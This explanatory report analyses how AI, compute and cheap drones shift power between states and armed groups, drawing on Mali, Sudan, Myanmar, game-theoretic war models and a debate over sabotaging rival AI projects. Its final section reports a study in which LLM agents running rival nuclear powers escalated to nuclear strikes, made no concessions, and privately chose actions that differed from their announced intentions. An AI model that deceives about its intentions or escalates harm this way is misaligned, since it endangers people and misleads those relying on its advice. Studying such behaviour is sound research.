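| 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 9.5 percent |

Having a hundred times as many agents multiplies the chance of success by between five and six against the easier target and by about 95 against the harder one. A weak actor with a copied model can therefore do well against poorly defended targets but is at a severe disadvantage against well-defended ones. The calculation somewhat overstates the larger actor's advantage, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways.

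An actor that needs only one success, such as a gang seeking a ransom from any company that will pay, can choose easy targets. A government that wants to protect every hospital or watch every opponent must cover all of them at once, so it needs more agents. This helps small actors cause damage and large actors govern.

Compute also determines who can improve a model. A ministry with a large data centre could train its copy further for its own purposes, while the cartel may have to wait for the next free release. Even running a large model takes some equipment. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of fourteen 80-gigabyte H100 chips, and running the model would take more memory still. A small group can rent that many chips, but the company that owns them may notice what the group is doing.

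### Will more countries be able to compete?

Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, argues that the AI market, which the United States and China now dominate, could become multipolar. Governments that no longer trust either country to keep supplying them are funding their own AI industries. Military budgets are growing, and some of the money goes to companies whose products also have civilian uses, much as American defence contracts once helped build Silicon Valley. Chatham House points to growing industries of this kind in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the UK and Ukraine.

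Closer ties between technology companies and their own governments could push other countries further in this direction. An Indian or Brazilian ministry, for example, may not want to rely on a company that works closely with the Pentagon. A fall in the value of AI companies might also help smaller countries, if investors moved money from expensive frontier models to cheap open ones. Competition would then depend more on using AI throughout an economy than on building the best model. Chatham House calls these conclusions speculative.

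The cost of frontier models could keep the market from becoming multipolar. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. Segal thinks middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union may never catch up if frontier models continue to need enormous amounts of compute, electricity and money, and if AI speeds up its own development. Leading companies could also cut a weaker state off from their models or chips in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

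A country doesn't need the world's best model to automate its tax office or guide a drone. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Many governments could train a comparable model, and open-weight models let others start from something much stronger. Either option would protect a government if a foreign company withdrew its service.

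It would protect them much less against a shortage of chips. A new AI industry in India or Brazil would still buy processors that depend on ASML's machines and, in most cases, on TSMC's factories. More countries competing to build models would make those two companies more important, since each newcomer would need something only they can supply.

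## Have cheap drones strengthened armed groups against states?

An armed group can fly a drone without a frontier model or a data centre. According to *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by the global conflict monitor ACLED, 469 non-state armed groups, from insurgents to drug cartels, used drones in at least one attack in the five years to 2025. ACLED counted 58 groups that did so for the first time in 2025, and found that such groups flew drones in at least 17 countries that year.

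The count shows how widely drones have spread but is a poor measure of power, because a gang that dropped one grenade counts as much as a rebel army with its own drone unit. States also became more involved in violence over the same years. ACLED found that government forces took part in 74 percent of violent events in 2025, the highest share since its coverage became global six years earlier. That share doesn't measure whether governments are winning, and much of the fighting was in Ukraine, where both sides are states. A single war between a government and rebels shows more clearly how drones affect the balance of power.

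### The Sahel since 2023

The Sahel is the dry belt south of the Sahara. Mali's military government is fighting two groups there that often work together. One is JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, and the other is the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led movement that wants an independent state in northern Mali. Russia supports the government with Africa Corps, a paramilitary force that replaced the Wagner mercenary group.

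JNIM first attacked with a drone in September 2023, according to a Reuters investigation, *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). A quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, dropped two homemade bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded. By mid-November 2026, ACLED had recorded 187 JNIM drone attacks, about five a month. The FLA and its predecessors had carried out another 48.

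Armed groups' drone pilots have improved. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, studied 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven countries. Among the attacks where they could judge the pilot's skill, beginners flew about 71 percent in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025. Groups also learn from one another faster than before, sometimes adopting a new method within two months.

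The separatists started later than JNIM but advanced faster, with foreign help. An FLA spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained the group in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. About ten months later, the separatists first used one-way attack drones, which explode on impact, in a battle at Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border. More than a hundred Malian and Russian soldiers died in that defeat, according to allAfrica's *Un mois après la reprise de Kidal, pourquoi l'armée n'a plus progressé* (2026), though it is unclear how many the drones killed.

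On 25 April 2026 JNIM and the FLA attacked army positions across Mali at the same time. A suicide car bomber killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. The FLA said it had retaken Kidal, the separatists' former stronghold in the far north, which the army and Wagner had captured in 2023. Russian troops withdrew from the town, and the rebels briefly held an intact control station for the army's large Turkish drones.

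Experts disagree about how much the rebels' drones contributed. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe drone skills learned in Ukraine as a major factor in the rebels' resurgence across the Sahel. Small Wars Journal's *JNIM's Mali Offensive and the Limits of Counterterrorism in the Sahel* (2026) summarises an interview in which the journalist Wassim Nasr called the weapons in the April offensive "nothing groundbreaking". Nasr listed small arms, rocket launchers and machine guns on motorcycles, and mentioned drones only for watching the battlefield. In Nasr's view, the change was that the groups had become much better at command and control. They had also formed an alliance in 2025, in which the FLA accepted sharia law in return for JNIM's military support.

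The published evidence from Kidal mostly fits Nasr's account. The FLA's footage shows only four drone attacks during the operation there, and the group has little reason to hide successful ones because it uses drone videos as propaganda. Lyammouri and Milnes think the FLA was short of operators, equipment and reliable drones. But drones used only for surveillance can still matter a great deal, because they help commanders coordinate several attacks at once.

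### Cheap drones and expensive targets

Governments in the Sahel used to control the air with jets and attack helicopters that rebels could rarely threaten. Now a drone that costs a few hundred dollars can damage an aircraft or fuel depot worth millions. Justyna Gudzowska of the investigative organisation The Sentry told Reuters that the economics favour the attacker.

Suppose a $500 drone attacks a $5 million aircraft. On average, the attacker destroys more than it spends if more than one attack in 10,000 succeeds. Moving troops also costs the state far more than it costs an armed group. Niccola Milnes told a conference in Morocco that moving a combat unit to Bamako, Mali's capital, had cost the state $3 million to $5 million, according to Le Point's *Conflits au Sahel* (2026). The rebels could send a few drones and several dozen fighters for a fraction of that.

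However, the price of a drone does not include most of the cost of using it well. In March 2026 the FLA used 18 pilots to send about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport. Using training data from Ukraine, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the pilots needed about 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones. At $500 each, the practice and attack drones together would have cost about $100,000, excluding pay and food.

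The attack at Gao also achieved little. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, satellite images from the next day showed no major damage, and the camp kept operating. The missiles probably cost far more than the drones they hit, so the attack may still have cost the defenders more than it cost the FLA. Lyammouri and Milnes note that even the most advanced attacks in the region have often done minimal damage.

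Destroying expensive equipment with cheap drones also helps a group only if it has enough drones to keep doing it. Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a shortage of drones probably holds these groups back more than a shortage of skill. The groups have shown that they can carry out every advanced type of attack, but they carry out none of them often. Ukraine produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and a group would need its own industry or a government willing to supply it to come close to that number.

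Some groups are trying to work around the shortage. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones* (2026) reports that one is building its own drones to attack the Nigerian military. JNIM makes its supply last by mostly using drones to drop bombs and return for reuse, although analysts told Reuters that it made more one-way attacks in 2026.

### Losing and retaking Kidal

The rebels held Kidal for less than six months. The Malian army and Africa Corps bombed the town and surrounding region for months, and the FLA and JNIM left before ground troops arrived on 6 October. allAfrica's *La reprise de Kidal «consolide» la Transition* (2026) attributes the victory to the government side's air superiority. The FLA similarly blamed the "disproportionate use of aerial assets" by the Russians, according to allAfrica's *Junta Forces Retake Strategic Town of Kidal* (2026).

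This complicates the Reuters finding that cheap drones have taken away governments' air superiority. Small drones can make an airfield dangerous, so the army has to guard its aircraft and sometimes loses one. But the drones couldn't stop those aircraft from bombing Kidal, and the rebels never controlled the air themselves.

Mali's relations with neighbouring Algeria had improved over the summer, which may also have helped the government. Some FLA officials saw the loss of Kidal as an indirect result, though they denied that Algeria had pressured them directly. Algeria seemed more willing to tolerate drone strikes near its border, where many of the separatists shelter.

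After the army recaptured Kidal, it could hardly govern the town. A month later, almost all the inhabitants had gone, and neither the governor nor the state administration had returned, although officials had announced a vaccination campaign. In Weber's terms, the government had shown that it could destroy resistance, but almost nobody remained in Kidal to obey its commands.

The army also stopped advancing. It kept bombing rebels further north but did not risk another battle like the one at Tinzaouaten. A Malian analyst told Radio France Internationale that the balance of force in the region had not changed, and that the army's long supply line became more fragile with every extra kilometre. On 5 November the FLA claimed new drone strikes on Malian and Russian positions at Anéfis, another town in the region. In September, JNIM had killed more than a hundred soldiers at Dioura, in central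 Mali.

Each side in Mali can stop the other from governing the north normally, but neither has managed to govern it. Cheap drones probably helped the rebels obstruct the government, although they had already won at Tinzaouaten with very little drone experience. Allen (2026) goes further in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, concluding that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage.

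States have also bought drones, with similarly mixed results. Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* reports that African governments have bought more of them each year since 2015, but that drones have not dramatically shifted the balance in favour of their armies. Both findings can be right if drones are better at preventing control than at establishing it.

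### Outside sponsors

A rebel group that depends on a foreign government for drone training can lose that help for reasons unrelated to its own war. According to CNN's *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can* (Kottasová, 2026), about 15 Ukrainian drone specialists were in northern Mali in September 2026 to help the rebels. One Ukrainian operator told CNN that he coordinated rebel operations remotely and that Ukrainians had helped take Kidal. The rebel Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) denies that Ukrainians were directly involved in its operations, and Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups.

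Ukraine is interested in Mali because Russian troops are there. If Russia left, or the war in Ukraine ended, Ukraine would have much less reason to help Tuareg separatists. The analyst Sergey Eledinov argues in allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) that 15 specialists could not change the character of the fighting, and that sending them leaves Ukraine with fewer at its own front. He also thinks Ukraine's involvement helps Mali's government, because it can now blame its defeats on foreign interference.

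Mali's government also has a sponsor, Russia. ADF's *Africa Corps Adds Drones in Mali* (2026) reports that Russia has used its larger Garpiya-A1 drones against both rebel groups, and that Africa Corps began using small drones like the rebels' in 2026. According to allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026), both African armies and armed groups appear to be acquiring Ukrainian know-how. That know-how can therefore strengthen a government in one country and an armed group in another.

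Armed groups also get help from non-state sponsors. UN experts reported that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its affiliates in the region. The affiliates' drone use is still cruder than that of JNIM and the FLA. Islamic State West Africa Province, which mostly fights Nigeria's army, has used attack drones 15 times since 2024, by ACLED's count.

In Sudan, outside support has given a non-state group weapons much closer to those of a government. The army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that once served the state, have been at war since 2023. allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* notes that both have used drones to gain ground, and that countries such as Turkey, China and Iran now export armed drones at lower prices. The United Arab Emirates denies widespread reports that it arms the RSF. In May 2025, drones struck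 Port Sudan, then the seat of the army's government, hundreds of kilometres from the front.

Neither side has won the war in Sudan. Combat drones have killed thousands of civilians there, according to *Drohnen in Afrikas Kriegen* (Schlindwein, 2026), and on 22 November 2026 they hit the government-held capital, Khartoum, for more than two hours. The war is weak evidence that cheap technology helps outmatched groups resist stronger opponents, because the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) were already a large army with money and foreign contacts before they had these drones. It is better evidence that a sponsor can give a non-state group air power close to a state's.

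### Myanmar and Colombia

Rebels in Myanmar made larger gains with drones than rebels in Mali did, but later lost some of those gains. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armed groups began an offensive in northern Shan State, using commercial drones to bomb army outposts. In August 2024 one of these groups captured Lashio, a city with a regional army headquarters. Lyammouri and Milnes count Myanmar's opposition among the few non-state forces that have launched large numbers of drones in coordination.

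By 2025 Myanmar's army was also flying large numbers of drones and had begun to retake territory. The rebels gave up Lashio in April of that year under pressure from China, which has a long border with their territory, controlled their supplies and could restrict their trade. Drones had helped them capture the city but gave them no protection against this pressure.

Colombia's armed groups have more limited aims. They fight the state and one another mainly over drug crops, illegal mines and smuggling routes, and none is close to taking over the country. In August 2025 a drone attack brought down a police helicopter that was supporting the removal of coca plants, killing thirteen officers. The authorities blamed dissidents from the FARC, a guerrilla army that made peace in 2016.

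A Colombian armed group doesn't have to defeat the government to benefit from a drone attack. If the police destroy fewer coca fields because flying there has become dangerous, the group earns more money and keeps more control over the area. Cheap drones may therefore help criminal groups more reliably than they help rebels who want to hold a capital or found a state.

### Mostly undefended targets

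Armed groups in the Sahel have so far mostly attacked places almost undefended against drones. Lyammouri and Milnes found that dedicated counter-drone defences engaged the attackers in only ten of the 245 incidents. A proper air-defence system appears to have fired at the drones in only one attack, at Gao, and that system was Russian. These attacks therefore show what drones can do against weak defences, and the armed groups' advantage could shrink if governments bought better defences.

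To estimate the effect of better defences, Lyammouri and Milnes simulated attacks on military bases, mines, pipelines and urban sites. They based the attacks on the 245 incidents and on data from Ukraine, and ran 10,000 simulated years for each combination of site, threat and defence. An integrated set of defences reduced expected losses by 48 to 89 percent, depending on the site. Even giving soldiers smoke grenades, which block a drone camera's view and can cost as little as $25, reduced simulated casualties by 17 to 25 percent, but no defender in the 245 incidents appears to have tried this.

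The percentages are uncertain because almost none of the real sites had the equipment the simulation tested. Attackers also adapt. The FLA controls some drones through long fibre-optic cables, so they can't be jammed. In the simulation, the same site with the same equipment suffered about twice the losses against the threat Lyammouri and Milnes projected for a year later.

Drones did the most harm in the simulation when fighters on the ground attacked at the same time. These combined assaults made up 16 percent of attacks on military bases but caused 65 percent of the expected casualties. Counter-drone equipment doesn't stop the fighters, so their share of the harm grew as the defences improved. A group with many drones but few fighters would be much less dangerous to a well-defended base.

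### One pilot for each drone

The drones in these wars have little autonomy. Most of the advanced attacks use first-person-view drones, which send live video to a pilot. Software keeps the drone stable, but the pilot chooses the target and steers the drone to it. Footage from Mali shows pilots locking on to vehicles and people, so some drones may have software that follows a target once a person has selected it. Lyammouri and Milnes list six types of drone attack in the region, and none involves a drone choosing its own target.

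In Ukraine, both sides use drones whose software can fly the last stretch after the pilot has picked the target, which helps when jamming cuts the pilot's connection. Choosing the target is harder to automate, for the reason Choussat gave about camouflaged allies. The problem may be worse in the Sahel, where a fighter on a motorcycle can look much like a trader on one.

The 25 drones at Gao were not an autonomous swarm, though news reports called them a swarm. According to Lyammouri and Milnes, NATO and the US Department of Homeland Security use the word only for drones that are autonomous and communicate with one another in flight. The FLA had 18 pilots and launched the drones in two waves, so it may well have had a pilot for every drone in the air.

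If one person could direct all 25 drones, the attack would need far less preparation. The table divides the training estimates for Gao equally among the 18 pilots and assumes that the single operator needs as much training as one of them did.

| | 18 pilots | One operator |
|---|---|---|
| Training hours | About 8,600 | About 480 |
| Practice drones | About 180 | About 10 |
| Drones for the attack | 25 | 25 |
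| Total drones | About 205 | About 35 |

More autonomy would also ease the shortage of drones by reducing the need for practice, in which the FLA probably used about seven times as many drones as it sent to Gao. The saving would be smaller if autonomous drones cost more or if the group lost many of them while testing the software.

Governments could gain even more from needing fewer pilots. Suppose rebels have 20 pilots and 50 drones, while the army has 100 pilots and 5,000 drones. If each drone needs its own pilot, the army can fly five times as many drones at once as the rebels. If one operator on each side could launch all of that side's drones, the army could fly a hundred times as many.

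An army short of recruits could also use autonomous drones to watch roads and small outposts. Mali has to spread its soldiers across the north, centre and south, and it relies on Russian fighters. More than 200 of them died there between July 2024 and August 2026, according to ACLED. Drones could reduce Mali's reliance on Russian fighters, but the government would then depend on whoever supplied the drones and updated their software. It would still need people to run Kidal's schools and courts.

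The Sahel's armies are far from having such fleets. JNIM publishes lists of the equipment it captures when it overruns a military post, and Lyammouri and Milnes found that these lists usually include at most one government drone.

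## When do rivals with autonomous forces fight over scarce resources?

Both sides have suffered heavy losses in the war in northern Mali, and neither governs the region. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that a scarcity of land, oil or water does not fully explain such wars, though people often cite it. Fighting destroys lives, money and equipment, so both rivals would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division they end up with after the war.

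### Why a split usually beats a war

Two states, A and B, want the same mineral deposit, which is worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B gets 40 − 10 = 30. A therefore prefers any deal that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 30, which means giving A less than 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

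If p is A's expected winnings before costs, and c is what the war costs each side, the range of acceptable deals is

p − c(A) < A's share < p + c(B)

The range is as wide as the two costs combined. Scarcity matters only indirectly, by raising the value of the resource relative to the cost of fighting for it. If the deposit became ten times as valuable and war cost the same, the range would shrink from 20 percent of the deposit's value to 2 percent.

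The argument assumes that the rivals would rather have a fair share than gamble for everything, and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually can, because states can pay each other money or make concessions on other matters. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that when the prize can't be divided, the underlying problem is one of commitment. A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it. Two rivals could toss a coin for a prize they can't divide, but only if each trusted the other to accept losing.

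### Cheaper wars and wrong guesses

If machines did the fighting and cut each side's cost from 10 to 2, the range of acceptable deals would shrink to between 58 and 62. A small disagreement about who is stronger could then prevent a deal. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 65 percent, while B thinks A's chance is only 55 percent. With costs of 10, A insists on at least 55 and B will concede up to 65, so they can still agree. With costs of 2, A insists on at least 63 and B will concede no more than 57, so they cannot.

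Rivals could avoid such disagreements by comparing what they know, but they often have a reason to hide it or lie about it. Software makes this worse, because a satellite can count drones in a field but can't show how well their software will work in a fight. If A has found a flaw that would let it switch off B's drones, it could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but B would then repair it. If A keeps the flaw secret, B remains too confident.

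Fearon suspects that leaders misjudge their chances in a war more often because wars are too complicated to predict than because their rivals keep secrets. Such mistakes are likely to be a serious problem with autonomous forces, since nobody has yet fought a large war with them.

Using machines would not necessarily make war less destructive, since two robot armies could still destroy the cities around them. But the leader who orders a war doesn't suffer all of the harm it does. Fearon leaves such leaders out of the theory, though he accepts that they matter a great deal in practice. A president who sends machines has fewer soldiers' families to answer to, so war could become less politically risky for the president even if it did just as much harm to the country.

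### When one side is about to grow stronger

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides agree about who is stronger. If war again costs each side 10, and A's chance of winning will soon rise from 60 to 90 percent, B can expect 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting now. Once A is stronger, it can expect 90 − 10 = 80 from a war and will accept no less in a deal, so B will get at most 20. Both sides would be better off than if they fought now if A promised B a permanent share of 35 and kept its promise. But B knows that A would have good reason to break the promise later, so B may choose to fight now.

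Fearon stresses that in such a case B attacks, even if it doesn't expect A to attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling much more of the world's oil would have given it far more power over a country that relied on oil.

A can sometimes prevent the war by paying B before the balance of power changes, for example by letting B extract and sell part of the deposit immediately. To do as well as it would by fighting, B would need a little over 11 in advance if A then bargained generously over the rest, or 30 if A later took everything it could. A has time to make such payments if power shifts slowly, but may not if it shifts suddenly.

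For a resource that produces income every year, Fearon derives a general condition for B to attack:

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is B's cost of war, measured in years of the resource's full income. δ is how much the states value next year's income relative to this year's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). When p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.9, the left side is positive only if δ is above two-thirds. A ruler who cares much more about this year than next will therefore accept the shift. A lower cost of war makes an attack more likely because it reduces the right side.

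Advanced AI could cause unusually large and sudden shifts in power, especially if progress speeds up as AI takes over research. One remedy is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. European powers used to do something similar, called compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains. The leader in AI could share its chips or its best models, though this would reduce its lead.

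Automation might also help the weaker state. B's prospects get worse partly because it will prefer a bad deal to a war once A is stronger. If B could use automation to commit itself to fighting rather than accepting worse terms, A would gain less from its extra strength, and B would have less reason to attack early. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. But A can't easily check that B's machines would act without orders, or that B would not change the software in a crisis. A machine could also start a war by mistake, which would leave both sides worse off.

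### Striking first, and resources that add to strength

Two states may both prefer peace to war, but if whoever attacks first is much more likely to win, each would do best by launching a surprise attack. With no higher authority to restrain them, neither can trust the other. No deal is stable if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a percentage of the value of what they are fighting over. If those losses are 10% for each side, the increase has to be more than 20 percentage points, but if they are 2% each, anything over 4 points is enough.

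Autonomous forces could give an advantage to the side that strikes first if one attack could disable a whole fleet, for example by exploiting a flaw in software that every machine runs. Cheap attack drones don't necessarily have this effect. Fearon shows that making attacks cheaper narrows the range of deals both sides would accept but doesn't create a commitment problem by itself. Weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely can even widen that range, because they frighten both sides.

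Fearon also doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about this advantage, but they had been at peace until then while holding the same weapons, and the issue became important only late in the crisis. The advantage of striking first probably makes other causes of war harder to deal with.

The commitment problem is worse when the resource makes its owner stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Chips and electricity also strengthen their owner, since a state that gives them up has less computing capacity in the next dispute. But Fearon found that this leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession greatly changes the balance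 of power. States can trade chips in small batches and adjust as they go, but they can't hand over Taiwan's chip factories gradually.

### How much effort rivals spend on fighting

Rivals who avoid war may still spend a great deal preparing for it. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied how much they spend under anarchy, which he defined as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each participant divides its effort between using what it has and fighting to keep it or get more. Such a system can be quite orderly. A later book version (2009) gives the examples of miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush and male elephant seals fighting over females.

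How the rivals divide the resources depends on their fighting effort, F, and on decisiveness, m:

share of A / share of B = (F of A / F of B)^m

Decisiveness, m, measures how strongly an advantage in fighting effort increases a side's share of the resources. If A fights twice as hard as B, A gets 59 percent of the resources when m is 0.5, 67 percent when m is 1, and 80 percent when m is 2.

*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses a similar formula for the chance of winning, and calls a contest "rich-rewarding" if the exponent is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" if it is below 1. Suppose a rival with 10 units and another with 90 stake everything, and the winner takes all 100. With an exponent of 0.5, the poorer rival wins a quarter of the time, so it ends up with 25 units on average, well above the 10 it staked. That average falls to about 1 unit if the exponent is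 2.

A simple version of Hirshleifer's setting shows how much effort goes into fighting. Each rival devotes a fraction f of its resources to fighting, so one with more resources can also field a larger force. If B holds half as much as A and both choose the same f, B's fighting effort is half of A's. Putting this into the formula above gives

share of A / share of B = (f of A / f of B)^M, where M = m / (1 − m)

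Each rival wants the largest possible income, which is its share multiplied by the fraction it doesn't spend on fighting, 1 − f. A slightly higher f wins a larger share but leaves less effort for production. With N equal rivals, the gain and the loss balance when

M(N − 1) / (N × f) = 1 / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = M(N − 1) / (N + M(N − 1))

| Decisiveness (m) | Effort spent fighting, 2 rivals | Effort spent fighting, 10 rivals |
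|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 percent | 47 percent |
| 0.75 | 60 percent | 73 percent |
| 0.9 | 82 percent | 89 percent |

As m approaches 1, the rivals put nearly all their effort into fighting. When m is 1 or more, the balance between them breaks down, because whoever gets ahead can use its gains to win even more. The next table starts with a 55–45 split and assumes that both rivals keep devoting the same fraction of their resources to fighting.

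| Rounds of fighting | Leader's share if m is 0.5 | Leader's share if m is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 percent | 55 percent |
| 1 | 52.5 percent | 60 percent |
| 2 | 51 percent | 69 percent |
| 4 | 50 percent | 96 percent |

If m is exactly 1, the split stays at 55–45, but a rival that fights even slightly harder than the other gains ground in every round until it has almost everything.

Low decisiveness is not enough to keep the rivals independent. Hirshleifer adds that their incomes must also stay above the minimum they need to survive. In the simple version, with total resources R, each rival's income is

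R / (N + M(N − 1))

If R is 100 and m is 0.5, two rivals get about 33 each and ten get about 5 each. If each needs at least 6 to survive, the system can support eight rivals. Raising m to 0.75 cuts the limit to four, because the rivals waste more on fighting. When incomes fall too low, anarchy may give way to hierarchy or to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, as fish do in the open sea.

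### When the poorer side fights harder

Hirshleifer found that the poorer side in a conflict often does surprisingly well, which he called the paradox of power. Caruso explains the calculation in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*. Two sides fight over what they produce but cannot seize each other's starting resources. If one side starts with 60 units and the other with 40, each does best by spending 25 on weapons. They use the rest to produce 50 units between them and get 25 each, so the poorer side ends up with as much as the richer one. The poorer side has less to lose by producing less, and it gains a share of what the richer side produces.

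In Hirshleifer's model, two rivals end up with equal amounts as long as the richer one starts with no more than three times as much as the poorer one. If they start with 90 and 10, the poorer side spends everything on weapons, and they end up with about 47 and 22. Hirshleifer's examples of poorer sides gaining on richer ones include Vietnam and the poor nomads who preyed on rich cities.

Decisiveness is 1 in this calculation, but neither side takes over, because the winner can't use what it captures to build a larger army. A rebel group that taxes a gold mine and spends the money as it comes in is in roughly this position. An army that seized chip factories and used the chips to run more drones would be closer to the version in which one side can end up with everything.

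Both versions use the ratio of the two sides' efforts, which makes complete disarmament impossible, because if one side had no weapons, the other could take everything with a single rifle. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* instead uses the difference between the two sides' efforts and has four possible outcomes: peace, submission, insurgency and war. In its analysis, better weapons are an important cause of conflict and less often help to end it.

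Peace may also mean that one side dominates. Caruso describes a 1992 study by the economist Stergios Skaperdas in which neither side arms if weapons are ineffective enough. If weapons are somewhat more effective, one side may arm alone and get its best result, while the other is better off not resisting.

### How autonomous forces could change the balance

Autonomous forces could raise decisiveness because software is easy to copy. An army can improve every drone overnight with a better targeting program, whereas training an infantry company improves only one part of the army. A successful hack could even turn part of the loser's fleet against it. But cheap drones that are easy to hide may let a beaten side keep fighting. The war in Mali looks like a case of low decisiveness so far, since the town the army won through its air superiority was nearly empty.

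The number of rivals also depends on what they are fighting over. Cheap drones can let new armed groups join a contest over a mine or a smuggling route, but few actors can compete for enough chips and electricity to run a million AI agents. Decisiveness could therefore be low in a crowded local conflict and high in a contest between two or three leading states.

Machines could let more groups survive on small incomes, because soldiers need food and pay every week, while a drone can sit in a box until somebody needs it. But heavy fighting uses up drones quickly, and replacing them takes a steady supply of batteries, motors and chips. A group that can't make these parts may depend more on foreign trade than a human army does, even if it needs less food. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac", automatic factories need minerals so badly that they go to war over them.

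An autonomous force whose income fell below the minimum it needed to operate might stop working, leaving its owner to surrender or find a sponsor. The loss of a supplier could therefore reduce the number of independent groups even if nobody defeated them in battle.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Like B before A grows stronger, a state that expects a rival to pull far ahead in AI could wait or go to war. It could also try to stop the rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state would hold back from building a destabilising AI system because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project. They compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

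*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes threats ranging from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to, as a last resort, physical attacks on AI facilities. Under mutual deterrence, both sides would slow down, whereas in a race each tries to slow its rival while speeding up its own work.

The earlier example shows when sabotage could replace war. Suppose A and B always agree on the middle of the range of deals both would accept. B then gets 40 if A's chance of winning stays at 60 percent and 10 if it rises to 90 percent. Suppose also that B loses 3 by carrying out sabotage and that A doesn't retaliate.

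| B's choice | What B can expect |
|---|---|
| Wait | 10 |
| Sabotage with a 50 percent chance of success | 22 |
| Go to war now | 30 |
| Sabotage with a 90 percent chance of success | 34 |

Covert sabotage is better for B than war only if B can count on it to stop the project. Otherwise, B may go to war. *Against racing to AGI* raises a similar concern about MAIM. AI could improve surveillance and make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of physical attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

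AI helps both attackers and defenders, so it is unclear whether it will make sabotage harder overall. The state with the best AI might be able to sabotage its rivals while protecting its own project, in which case the threat would no longer be mutual.

MAIM also requires each state to know what its rivals are doing. A state that misjudges a rival's project might attack a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. Deterrence works only if a state that holds back can expect its rivals to leave it alone. If they keep sabotaging its ordinary AI research, it gains nothing by holding back and may as well build the strongest system it can.

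A threat of physical attack is also less believable against a nuclear power, especially while its AI project looks harmless. MAIM is therefore most convincing while covert sabotage still works reliably and states can tell which projects to worry about.

### AI agents in a simulated nuclear crisis

Fearon and Hirshleifer assumed that rivals act rationally. If governments rely on AI for advice or delegate decisions to it, how AI agents behave in a conflict will also matter. Payne, at King's College London, studied how such agents behave using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two agents led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union during the early Cold War. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

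In each turn, each agent assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both agents acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and other cities. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating by accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

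At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Eight of the 30 available actions involved some concession, and no agent chose one. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Threats usually failed. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the opponent reduced its level of escalation only 25 percent of the time.

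In one scenario, two states competed for the last accessible deposits of rare earth minerals, and whichever controlled more territory after 15 turns won the whole concession. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in this scenario with the deadline enforced, and used nuclear weapons in both. In one game, Gemini threatened to attack its opponent's cities, declaring "we either win together or perish together".

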